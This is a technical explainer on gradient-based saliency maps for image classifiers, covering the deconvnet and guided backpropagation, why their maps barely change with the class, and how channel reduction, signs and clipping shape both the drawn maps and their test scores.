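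Apart from the starting value, only the ReLU rule differs. The deconvnet starts its backward pass from the activation, while the gradient computation starts from 1. This affects only the brightness of the picture, because multiplying the starting value by a positive number multiplies every later value by the same number.

The ReLU rule determines how much the picture depends on the photograph. The ordinary backward pass uses the photograph in two ways, through the positions of the maxima in the pooling layers and through the set of active ReLUs. The deconvnet uses only the positions of the maxima, so in a network made only of convolutions and ReLUs, it produces the same picture for every photograph, apart from brightness.

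The two-unit network from the first section, S = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2 · ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), has no pooling, so the deconvnet gives the same result for any input. In the backward pass, the units receive the values 3 and −2. The deconvnet replaces −2 with 0, and the result is 3 · (2, 1) = (6, 3). It gives (6, 3) even at (−1, 0), where both units are inactive and the gradient is (0, 0).

### Guided backpropagation

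Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran into this limitation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) because their network had no max-pooling. It instead shrank the image using convolutions with a stride greater than 1. The network had about a sixth as many weights as the 2012 ImageNet winner, and its accuracy on ImageNet was close to the winner's.

Without switches or an input image, the deconvnet gave clear pictures of what units in the first three layers respond to, but it produced no recognisable structure for higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues explained that a higher unit responds to many versions of a pattern, so no single picture can represent them all. A useful reconstruction for a higher unit therefore has to start from a particular input image.

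Guided backpropagation combines the ReLU rules of plain backpropagation and the deconvnet, passing a value back only if the unit was active in the forward pass and the value is positive. Which units are active depends on the input image, so the result also depends on the image, as it did with the deconvnet's max-pooling switches. Blocking negative values removes the influence of units that would lower the activation being studied.

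To compare the methods with and without switches, they replaced the strides with 2 by 2 max-pooling after training, which provided switches for the deconvnet. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. In the highest layers, guided backpropagation gave much clearer pictures than the plain gradient.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the deconvnet, because the network had not been trained with the pooling layers. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged this and added a control using a network trained with max-pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. They judged all of these results by eye, so the experiments show that the pictures are clearer but don't measure how well the pictures describe the unit.

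### The three rules side by side

Let z be the weighted sum that entered a ReLU in the forward pass, and R the value that reaches the unit in the backward pass. The three rules treat four units as follows:

| Rule | z = 2, R = −1 | z = −1, R = 4 | z = 3, R = 5 | z = −2, R = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient: keep R if z > 0 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Deconvnet: keep R if R > 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
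| Guided backpropagation: keep R if z > 0 and R > 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation changes the true gradient only by removing values. The deconvnet also removes values, but it lets a positive value such as 4 through at an inactive unit, where a tiny change cannot affect the output. Sarpong and Commey describe both methods as suppressing additional gradients, which is accurate only for guided backpropagation.

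Kim and colleagues prove that guided backpropagation is the same as RectGrad with a threshold of zero. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that other researchers reinvented guided backpropagation under the name DeSaliNet. That paper tested two versions each of deconvnet and guided backpropagation, one that changed every ReLU and one that changed only those in convolutional layers. A study that uses either method should therefore report which ReLUs it changed.

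### From units to classifications

A class score is also a unit, so the procedure can start from one. Simonyan and colleagues had already pointed out that gradients work for any layer, and they used them for class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus had visualised convolutional layers. Springenberg and colleagues started their control from the last layer of their network, which contains the class scores.

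By 2016 this use was common. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) applied guided backpropagation to a network that answers questions about pictures, to find which parts of the picture and which words of the question mattered for its answer. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues wrote that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures of the features important for a classification.

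Grün and colleagues also compared four networks, with top-1 errors from 23.4% to 41.8%, and observed that the more accurate networks had more sharply focused maps. But they showed maps for only two photographs, and the networks differed in depth and pooling as well as accuracy. Sharpness is also poor evidence of a good explanation here, since *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that deconvnet and guided backpropagation partly reconstruct the input image.

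Both methods are still used for this purpose. Captum, a software library for PyTorch networks, lists them alongside gradient times input in its overview of *attribution algorithms*. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) uses guided backpropagation to explain the logits of a network that classifies heart recordings. It writes the result as a derivative of the logit, although the changed rule means the result is no longer a derivative.

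### What the changed rules lose

The true gradient predicts the effect of a small change in the input, and the modified versions do not. In the two-unit network at (4, 1), both units are active and the gradient is (2, 9). Guided backpropagation blocks the −2 that arrives at the second unit and gives (6, 3), as does the deconvnet. Raising one input by 0.1 shows the difference:

| Change | Actual rise in score | Gradient's prediction | Guided backpropagation's prediction |
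|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ from 4 to 4.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| x₂ from 1 to 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Guided backpropagation ranks the two inputs in the wrong order. It also gives (6, 3) at (1, 2), so its map would not show that the network responds differently at these two points. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged this and called the result an "imputed" version of the gradient.

Both methods also lose evidence against a class. When a unit lowers the score, the value passed back to it is negative, and both methods replace that value with zero. The unit then passes no attribution back to its inputs, and the same happens at every ReLU layer. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that both methods can therefore fail to highlight inputs that lower the output. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation map, has the same weakness.

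Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet also discard some evidence in favour of a class. In the muzzle-and-tail example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), the muzzle raises the score by switching off a unit that lowers it. At a = b = 0, the true derivative for a is (−1) · (−1) = 1. Both methods replace the first −1 with zero before it is multiplied by the second, so the muzzle's value is zero. At a = b = 1, saturation makes the true gradient zero, and both methods also give zero.

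A finished map can still contain negative numbers because the backward pass multiplies by the first layer's weights after the last ReLU. These numbers do not reliably show evidence against the class, since the pass has already discarded every negative value that reached a ReLU.

The original purpose of these methods was to find which pattern excites a unit, and someone doing that can reasonably ignore what inhibits the unit. But a network may classify an image as "dog" partly because nothing in it lowered the score for that class, and an explanation of that classification has to include inhibition.

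### Networks without ReLUs

Many newer networks have no ReLUs. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) notes that many transformers, including the language models BERT and RoBERTa, use an activation function called GELU. Wróbel and colleagues treat it as an input multiplied by a smooth gate,

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The gate is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to 1 for large positive ones, so a unit is never simply on or off. The slope is Φ(z) + z · φ(z), where φ is the normal density, and it is slightly negative for z below about −0.75.

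A negative slope changes the sign of whatever passes through. It therefore matters whether one removes negative values before or after multiplying by the slope, a choice that makes no difference for a ReLU. If the four units in the earlier table were GELUs, the results would be:

| Rule | z = 2, R = −1 | z = −1, R = 4 | z = 3, R = 5 | z = −2, R = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | −1.09 | −0.33 | 5.06 | 0.26 |
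| Remove negative values before the unit | 0 | −0.33 | 5.06 | 0 |
| Remove negative values after the unit | 0 | 0 | 5.06 | 0.26 |
| Multiply by the gate Φ(z) only | −0.98 | 0.63 | 4.99 | −0.07 |

Either of the two middle rows could be called guided backpropagation for GELUs, but neither would stop all negative values in a transformer, because the transformer's skip connections let values bypass the GELUs.

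Captum changes the backward pass only at ReLU modules, so in a network that has GELUs instead, it returns the plain input gradient under the name of guided backpropagation. It also leaves the backward pass unchanged at any ReLU written as a function call instead of a module, as its documentation warns. Users should therefore check a network's activation functions before they interpret such a map.

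*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* applies the rule in the last row of the table to smooth activations. Like DAVE, this rule ignores how the gate changes with the input, and it keeps negative values. For ReLUs, the paper uses a gradual switch, so a unit just below its threshold still passes back some of the signal.

The paper tested these rules by substituting them for the gradient in four existing methods, including SmoothGrad. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images, two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Scores improved in 46 of 60 comparisons and worsened in seven. The gains were less consistent for the transformer, with 13 improvements and five declines in 20 comparisons. The paper did not compare the new rules with guided backpropagation, so these results don't show whether keeping negative values gives better maps than discarding them.

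## Why do guided backpropagation images barely change with the class?

A guided backpropagation image computed from the score for "tabby cat" looks almost the same as one computed from the score for an unrelated class. The method has little class sensitivity, the degree to which a saliency map changes with the chosen class. This is a serious fault in a method for explaining classifications, because the image can't show why the network preferred one class to another. The deconvnet has the same fault.

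Mahendran and Vedaldi published one of the first reports of the effect in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016). They compared the plain gradient, the deconvnet and DeSaliNet, their version of guided backpropagation. Each backward pass depends on a starting value, which selects a unit, and on a record of the forward pass (the active ReLUs, the pooling maxima or both). They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, kept this record fixed, and started the backward pass from the most active unit of a layer, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, especially when the pass started near the output. The record evidently affects the picture much more than the choice of unit does.

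This also affects pictures of what a single unit responds to. Zeiler and Fergus made such pictures from photographs that strongly activated the unit. A photograph that activates a dog-face unit probably contains a dog's face, so a method that only traced the photograph would also show a dog's face.

Mahendran and Vedaldi reported that plain gradient maps also barely change with the class. Nie, Zhang and Patel disagree in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. On VGG-16, they found that the plain gradient map of a tabby cat changed greatly from class to class, while guided backpropagation and DeconvNet gave nearly the same picture for every class. The two reports may concern different kinds of change, since two noisy maps can cover the same object and still differ at nearly every pixel.

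### How the image comes back

Nie and colleagues explain why the images barely change by showing that the modified backward pass partly rebuilds the input image. They first analyze an untrained network with one convolutional layer of N filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that outputs the class scores. All weights are drawn randomly from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

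Write y for one patch of the image, wᵢ for filter i, and vᵢ for the weight that connects this filter's output at the patch to the chosen class score. The values vᵢ arrive at the ReLUs in the backward pass. Each method then sends a different sum back to the patch:

| Method | Sum sent back to the patch |
|---|---|
| True gradient | Σ vᵢ wᵢ over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0 |
| Deconvnet | Σ max(vᵢ, 0) wᵢ over all filters |
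| Guided backpropagation | Σ max(vᵢ, 0) wᵢ over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0 |

A filter fires on the patch if wᵢ · y > 0, which means that the two, drawn as arrows, are less than 90 degrees apart. Random filters have no preferred direction. For every firing filter that leans to one side of y, another one leaning equally far to the other side is just as likely, so the sideways parts cancel and the average points along the patch. If filters that don't fire count as zero, the average is

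c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖,

where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch, the square root of the sum of its squared values.

Whether this average survives depends on the incoming values. About half of the vᵢ are negative, so the true gradient subtracts about as many filters as it adds, and only noise remains. Guided backpropagation keeps the positive vᵢ, whose average, counting the others as zero, is c/√(2π). Since the two kinds of weights are independent, the averages multiply, and for large N the sum is approximately

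N · c²/(2π) · y/‖y‖.

Another class has other random values vᵢ, but their average is the same, and so is the result.

A two-pixel patch, y = (1, 0), shows this. Let the filters be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each occurring twice, once with v = 1 and once with v = −1. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) fire.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | (1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) − (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
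| Deconvnet | (1, 1) + (1, −1) + (−1, 1) + (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) + (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

Guided backpropagation returns the patch at twice its brightness. With random weights, the other two sums don't cancel completely, but the remainder grows only as √N, while the guided sum grows as N.

The last step puts the patches back in their places and adds them up where they overlap. Each patch has been divided by its own length, so the sum does not generally reproduce the image. The proof therefore assumes that all patches have the same length. Under that assumption, the sum equals the image multiplied by a constant, except near the border.

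Photographs don't satisfy this assumption, because bright patches are longer than dark ones if black is coded as 0. Consider a row of pixels that jumps from 1 to 4, with patches of two neighbouring pixels. Around the jump, the sums are:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixel | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of the normalised patches | 1.41 | 0.95 | 1.68 | 1.41 |

One region is four times as bright as the other, but both come out the same grey, and only the jump between them is visible. The theorem therefore shows that guided backpropagation recovers the local structure of the photograph, though not necessarily its brightness. The conclusion about classes still holds, because the lengths of the patches do not depend on the class.

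### Pooling, depth and training

The deconvnet recovers nothing in this network because its sum includes filters that didn't fire. With max-pooling, each value goes back to the position of its block's maximum, which is usually positive, so the filter usually did fire there. The recorded positions therefore substitute for the missing ReLU record. If a block's four outputs were independent, at least one would be positive in 15 of 16 cases, but neighbouring patches overlap, so the real share is somewhat lower.

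It's an imperfect substitute because some blocks contain only zeros, and an active position that doesn't hold the maximum receives nothing. Nie and colleagues suggest this might explain the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures.

For deeper random networks, they approximate the values that reach the first layer as independent normal variables with mean zero, so that the argument for one layer still applies. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, point out that once a higher layer has discarded negative values, the values it passes down are related to the activations below, which conflicts with the independence assumption. They prove that if a layer's filters are at right angles to one another and equally long, incoming values proportional to the activations give a result at least as close to the image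 as independent values do.

Zheng and colleagues also prove the result for one layer without assuming normally distributed weights. The filters only need to have no preferred direction, as the symmetry argument suggests. They tested this on VGG-16 with three kinds of random weights. Weights drawn from a ring, which favours no direction, recovered the image about as well as normally distributed ones. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favour some directions, did much worse and distorted the colours.

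Training also gives the filters preferred directions. In the first layer, many filters come to detect edges, so a patch of plain sky may activate none of them and disappear from the picture. Higher layers discard more patches. The result is a partial copy of the image, mostly edges and textures, often with less background. We can learn something about the network from this filtering, but it is much the same for every class.

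For trained networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 all produce nearly the same picture. Suppose that two such units have the pictures (10, 9) and (9, 10), and that one class adds the first unit's activation and subtracts the second's, while a rival class does the opposite:

| Class weights | Signed sum | Positive weights only |
|---|---|---|
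| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (10, 9) |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (9, 10) |

The signed sum cancels what the units share and leaves only the difference, which depends on the class. Keeping only the positive weights preserves the shared part, which is so large that the maps for the two classes look alike.

The evidence that the units' pictures are so similar is weak. Nie and colleagues compared the histograms of the weights into two randomly chosen units and found them nearly identical. But two units with weights (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) also have identical histograms, and they respond most strongly to different inputs. For trained networks, the argument therefore depends more on experiments than on the derivation.

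### Tests on random and trained networks

Nie and colleagues first tested the theory on networks with random weights. In a layer of 256 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the plain gradient and the deconvnet produced noise. Adding max-pooling made the deconvnet image recognisable too, but did not change the other two. In a random VGG-16, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the fine detail of the photograph. ResNet-50 gave similar results with some grid-like texture, which they tentatively attribute to the skip connections.

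A fully connected layer with 4,096 units produced only noise. Each of its filters covers the whole image, so the average needs far more filters to converge. Even with 70,000 units and an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels to save memory, the picture was worse than one from a convolutional layer with 64 filters. Nie and colleagues conclude that local connections are essential for clear pictures.

The size of the filters can't be the whole reason. The fully connected layer had 5.7 filters for every value in the reduced image, while the convolutional layer had only 0.44 for every value in a patch. But each pixel lay in about 12 overlapping patches, so the patches' errors partly averaged out. The convolutional picture also had about 12 times as many pixels, so a viewer could more easily see a shape through the noise.

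Nie and colleagues measured class sensitivity by computing maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images and taking the distance between the two maps. For both a random and a trained VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. In the trained network, the deconvnet's maps differed slightly more than those of guided backpropagation. A large distance doesn't make a map useful, since the random network's gradient maps are noise and still differ greatly between classes.

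They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation and deconvnet images stayed almost the same. This result confirms that the modified methods don't depend on the network's decision. It is weaker evidence that the plain gradient map does depend on it, because gradient maps can also change under small amounts of noise that don't change the prediction. A control with random noise of the same size would have separated the effect of the new classification from the effect of slightly changing the image.

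The most informative test used a VGG-16 with trained weights up to a chosen layer and random weights after it. As more convolutional layers received trained weights, the guided backpropagation picture lost more of the background. Once the trained weights reached the start of the fifth and last convolutional block, the picture hardly changed, even when all the fully connected layers were random. Those layers turn the extracted features into class scores, so a picture that barely depends on their weights can't explain why the network chose a class.

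In a reverse test, Nie and colleagues trained every layer except one, which they randomised. Randomising the first convolutional layer blurred the picture. With the first layer of the third block randomised, the picture stayed sharp but kept much of the background. With the first layer of the fifth block randomised, it stayed sharp and the background was removed. So the early layers affect the picture most.

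For comparison, they applied a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. Its output looked much like the guided backpropagation images, except that it kept all the edges in the background. The difference between the two roughly indicates what the trained network adds.

### Convergence to a single direction

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same insensitivity in many other methods with a modified backward pass and proved why it occurs in some of them. The proof concerns a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in which each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions only, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries.

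Such matrices mix their inputs but never subtract one from another. Suppose every layer has two units and the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Starting from two perpendicular vectors gives:

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

After five layers, the starting vector has little effect on the result. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of infinitely many such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which sends every vector in the same direction. The proof assumes that the matrices themselves approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Real networks have a finite number of layers, but the convergence can be fast. In simulations with matrices the size of VGG-16's layers, the columns were the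 same up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutions converge more slowly across the image than fully connected layers, because each position mixes only with its neighbours.

The proof covers only some of the methods they tested:

| Method | Basis of the claim | Does it converge? |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with positive contributions only, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, which use the same rule | Proof and measurement | Yes |
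| PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which use signal patterns | Partial argument and measurement | Yes |
| LRP with positive contributions weighted 2 and negative ones 1 | Measurement | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvnet, RectGrad | Measurement | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Measurement and an explanation | No |
| Gradient times input | Measurement | No |

Guided backpropagation falls outside the proof because its filters contain negative weights. It removes negative values only at the ReLUs, so the backward pass is no longer a product of fixed matrices. For the theory of this case, Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues. (One of them, Leon Sixt, had pointed out an error in the proof of the image-recovery theorem.)

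To measure convergence, they replaced the values at a chosen layer with two random vectors and ran the backward pass from each. They compared the results at every lower layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They used 200 images with five random vectors per image, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10. Every method except DeepLIFT and gradient times input reached a similarity of at least 0.99, although LRP with weights of 5 and 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16.

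They also compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, using a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical pictures. The converging methods scored very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. Weight-randomisation tests support the same conclusion. Guided backpropagation pictures stay nearly the same when the last layers are randomised, although Sixt and colleagues found that a bug had exaggerated this effect in the original test by Adebayo and colleagues.

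The result for RectGrad contradicts an earlier claim by Kim and colleagues. They argued that RectGrad avoids the image-recovery theorem's conclusion because the method's threshold depends on the product of activation and gradient, which isn't normally distributed. They also presented maps of adversarially altered images as evidence of class sensitivity. But a method can violate a theorem's assumptions and still behave as the theorem predicts, and Sixt and colleagues measured convergence at the threshold Kim and colleagues recommend.

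DeepLIFT passes because its positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. They consider negative values essential to class sensitivity, which fits the small example above, where only the signed sum separated the classes.

Subtracting one class's map from another's also separates the two classes. In the example, (10, 9) − (9, 10) = (1, −1). A variant called Contrastive LRP similarly subtracts a map for all the other classes. But Sixt and colleagues object that the underlying convergence is still there, so the difference must come from whatever small variation remains after the backward pass.

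They suggest three reasons why so few people had noticed the problem. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a prediction, so users tend to blame the network for a strange map. The usual image datasets have one class of object per picture, so a map that outlines the object looks right whichever class it was computed for. And it may not matter much in some applications if the maps ignore the later layers.

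### What the pictures can still be used for

A picture that contains little information about the class may still show which details of the image pass through the network. Zheng and colleagues defend guided backpropagation and related methods on these grounds, arguing that they show what information from the image a network uses and don't score the importance of each pixel.

They support this by starting the backward pass from the activations of successive layers of a trained VGG-16. In a photograph of a bird, colour disappeared in the lower layers, and leaves and branches only in the higher ones. The network also misclassified a loupe, a small magnifying glass, as a bathtub. There, the colour and background faded from layer to layer, while a drain and a human figure became more prominent. This could plausibly explain the mistake, but Zheng and colleagues already knew the wrong answer when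 they interpreted the pictures.

Whether a picture describes one particular unit depends on the unit's depth. Zheng and colleagues compared pictures made from the strongest 10% of a layer's activations with those made from the weakest 10% of its nonzero ones. In the lower layers, the two kinds of picture clearly differed in how well they matched the input, but this difference vanished in the higher layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi likewise found that changing the unit affected the picture least near the output. The defence is therefore reasonable for early layers but weak for the deep units whose meaning is hardest to find by other means.

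In another test, Zheng and colleagues fed guided backpropagation pictures back into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They scored each picture by how closely the evidence for the chosen class at the last layer matched that from the original image. The network classified images with close matches correctly more often than the rest, so the score may help predict errors. A high score doesn't show that a picture isolates the decisive information, because an exact copy of the original image would get a perfect score.

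Some tasks don't need class sensitivity. Mahendran and Vedaldi used plain gradients and DeSaliNet, with a segmentation algorithm, to separate foreground objects from backgrounds, and came close to the best results on an ImageNet segmentation task. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where small local features are predictive and the scan contains no competing object. Even there, the map shows only where such features are, and separate evidence is needed to claim that they led to the diagnosis.

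Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided picture by a coarse heatmap to try to supply the missing class information. If the guided picture is the same for every class, all the class sensitivity comes from the heatmap. In a ResNet-50, the last convolutional layers have a 7-by-7 grid, so each position corresponds to about 32 by 32 pixels of a standard 224-by-224 image. The heatmap can brighten or dim a region of this size, but it can't select different details within the region for "cat" and "dog".

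Sixt and colleagues observed this limitation in a related method, which uses the ordinary LRP rule in the fully connected layers and a converging rule in the convolutional ones. When they randomised a VGG-16, the method's maps changed mostly in the brightness of whole regions, while the structure within those regions stayed the same. A combined map can therefore be a fair guide to where the evidence for a class lies, but its outlines are sharper than the class information justifies.

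Researchers still use guided backpropagation. Zheng and colleagues ran their tests on ResNet-18 in 2025, and the heart-recording study used the method to explain class scores that same year. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey listed it as their example of a modified backward pass that fails sanity checks. Anyone who uses it to explain a classification can check for the problem by running one more backward pass to make a second picture, for a class plainly absent from the image. If the two pictures look alike, neither explains the network's choice of class.

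## How much of a saliency map comes from the way it is drawn?

A backward pass through an image classifier produces three signed numbers for every pixel, one per colour channel. To draw a saliency map, these must be converted to a single brightness or colour per pixel, within a fixed range. Whoever draws the map has to choose how to combine the three numbers, what to do with their signs and which value to show as white. These choices can change which pixel is brightest, and even which method does best in a comparison.

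Take three pixels from one gradient array:

| Pixel | Derivatives for red, green, blue | Sum | Largest magnitude | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, −0.4, −0.1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| B | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| C | (−0.4, −0.4, −0.4) | −1.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 |

The Euclidean length is the square root of the summed squares, which for A is √(0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01) ≈ 0.65. If brighter means more positive, B is the brightest pixel when the map shows the sum. A is brightest when it shows the largest magnitude, and C is brightest when it shows the Euclidean length.

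The three columns measure the effects of different changes to a pixel. The sum is the rate at which the score rises as the pixel brightens equally in all three channels. The largest magnitude is the rate at which the score changes when only the most influential channel changes. The Euclidean length is the rate at which the score rises under the small colour change that raises it fastest. Brightening pixel A does not change the score, so its sum is zero, but making it redder and less green would raise the score. A map of sums would hide this sensitivity to hue.

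Simonyan and colleagues used the largest gradient magnitude across the color channels at each pixel. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* found no consensus in the literature on how to combine the channels and tried ten ways.

### Signs

A map can show positive and negative values in different colours, drop the negative values, or show absolute values. With the sums in the table, the first option shows B and C in different colours, the second shows only B, and the third makes C brighter than B.

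*SmoothGrad* recommends choosing between signed gradients and their absolute values according to the data. MNIST digits are always white on black, so a positive derivative means that a brighter pixel at that position would support the class. In ImageNet photographs, the same object can be lighter or darker than its surroundings. A classifier that recognises a ball by its contrast with the background has positive derivatives on a white ball against a dark background and negative ones on a dark ball against a bright background, so the sign doesn't show whether a pixel belongs to a ball. The paper reports that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, judged by eye, and offers the contrast argument as one possible explanation.

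A map drawn with absolute values no longer shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. Absolute values can also make two maps look more alike, as they did for gradient times input when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* compares absolute and signed maps of the same predictions on traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and finds that they highlight notably different regions.

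The order of the steps also matters. Adding A's three derivatives and then taking the absolute value gives 0, while taking the absolute values first and then adding them gives 1.

### How much channel reduction changes a test score

Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, measured the effect on photographs of barley grains. They trained one network to detect pink fusarium, a fungal infection that leaves pink markings, and another to detect grains missing part of their skin. Both were about 96% accurate. They combined the colour channels of each attribution in four ways and scored the resulting maps.

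One score comes from pixel flipping. It replaces pixels with the image's mean value, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls over the first 20% of pixels. The other score compares the map with an outline drawn by a person. It is the chance that a randomly chosen pixel inside the outline ranks above a randomly chosen pixel outside it. Higher is better for both. The results for pink fusarium were:

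| Channel reduction | Pixel flipping, plain gradient | Pixel flipping, guided backpropagation | Match with outline, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.697 | 0.100 | 0.731 |
| Largest signed value | 0.390 | 0.388 | 0.958 |
| Largest magnitude | 0.304 | 0.431 | 0.955 |
| Root mean square | 0.307 | 0.432 | 0.956 |

The mean ranks pixels exactly as the sum does, and the root mean square ranks them as the Euclidean length does. In the pixel-flipping test, the plain gradient beats guided backpropagation by a wide margin with averaged channels but loses to it with magnitudes. For the plain gradient, the better choice also depends on which of its two scores is used.

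The pixel-flipping result is likely due to the test favouring maps that keep the sign of the gradient. Suppose a pixel is brighter than the image's mean by the same amount d in every channel. Replacing it with that mean changes the score by about −d times the sum of its three derivatives, so the mean of the derivatives is the right quantity for predicting the fall in score. The researchers masked the background of each photograph, and if the mask is black, most grain pixels are brighter than the image's mean. A map of magnitudes would also give high ranks to pixels whose replacement raises the score.

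The outline test penalises maps that keep their signs. If half the pixels inside an outline have large positive values, the other half have large negative values and every pixel outside is near zero, ranking by signed value puts half of the outlined pixels first and half last. The map then scores 0.5, no better than chance, while ranking by absolute value would give it a perfect 1.

Neither test settles which reduction is right. A single annotator drew the outlines, and only on images where the answer seemed obvious. Tětková and colleagues also used the outlines as a ranking for pixel flipping. For pink fusarium, the outlines scored 0.180, below the plain gradient with any of the four reductions. The network evidently did not rely mainly on the areas the annotator marked, so a map that matches them well is weak evidence of what the network used. The effect of the reduction also depends on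 the task. For skinned grains, the gradient's pixel-flipping score varied only between 0.504 and 0.548.

A map's test score can improve even when the order of its pixels by brightness stays the same. The CLEVR-XAI study used computer-generated scenes of simple objects and a network that answers questions about them, so the object that matters is known. "Mass accuracy" is the share of a map's total brightness that falls on this object. If the object covers K pixels, "rank accuracy" is the share of the map's K brightest pixels that lie on it. Combining the colour channels by squared Euclidean length generally gave the best mass accuracy, and taking the largest magnitude gave the best rank accuracy for every method with channels to combine.

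Squaring helps mass accuracy because it exaggerates differences. Take an object of 100 pixels with a derivative of 2 and a background of 900 pixels with a derivative of 1:

| Brightness of a pixel | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 18% | 100% |
| Square | 31% | 100% |
| Fourth power | 64% | 100% |

The CLEVR-XAI study used the fourth power of the derivatives in one of its reported results. It reports the best-scoring variant of each method, and the variant behind the plain gradient's mass accuracy of 0.49 squared the derivatives, then squared them again when combining the channels. Few people would draw a map this way, so the score is weak evidence of how the usual map would perform.

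### One extreme pixel

A few derivatives in an array are often much larger than the rest. Suppose a map of 100 by 100 pixels shows the largest derivative magnitude at each pixel, and 99% of the values are at most 0.5 but one is 25. The simplest way to display the map is to divide every value by the maximum and multiply by 255. A value of 0.5 then becomes grey level 5 out of 255, so the viewer sees a white dot on an almost entirely black square.

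*SmoothGrad* warns that maps can turn out almost entirely black for this reason and recommends capping the values at the 99th percentile. The cap also changes which differences remain visible:

| Pixel | Value | Grey level, no cap | Grey level, capped at 0.5 | Grey level, capped at 0.5 with a floor at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5 | 255 | 255 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 153 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 4 | 204 | 0 |
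| D | 25 | 255 | 255 | 255 |

With the cap, A, B and C are easy to tell apart, but A and D look the same even though D is 50 times as large. If an adversary would exploit the extreme pixel, the capped map hides the most useful information in the array.

The last column adds a floor, as in *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023). This procedure raises every value below the 80th percentile to that percentile, lowers every value above the 99th to the 99th, and rescales the result to the range 0 to 1. Here the 80th percentile is assumed to be 0.4. At least four fifths of any map drawn this way is black, even if the map is pure noise, so a dark background doesn't show that the saliency method rated the background as unimportant.

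### Scaling each map separately

Dividing a map by its own maximum or 99th percentile removes its overall magnitude, so a map whose derivatives are all a tenth as large as another's produces the same picture.

Dividing each map by its own maximum can mislead a reader who compares classes. Suppose two pixels have derivatives of 4 and 2 for "cat" and of 1 and 0.9 for "dog". The scaled maps are (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.9). The second pixel looks more important for "dog", although changing it would move the cat score more than twice as much as the dog score. The cat-and-dog pictures in *SmoothGrad* use such scaling, so their colours compare relative values within each map, not the actual derivatives.

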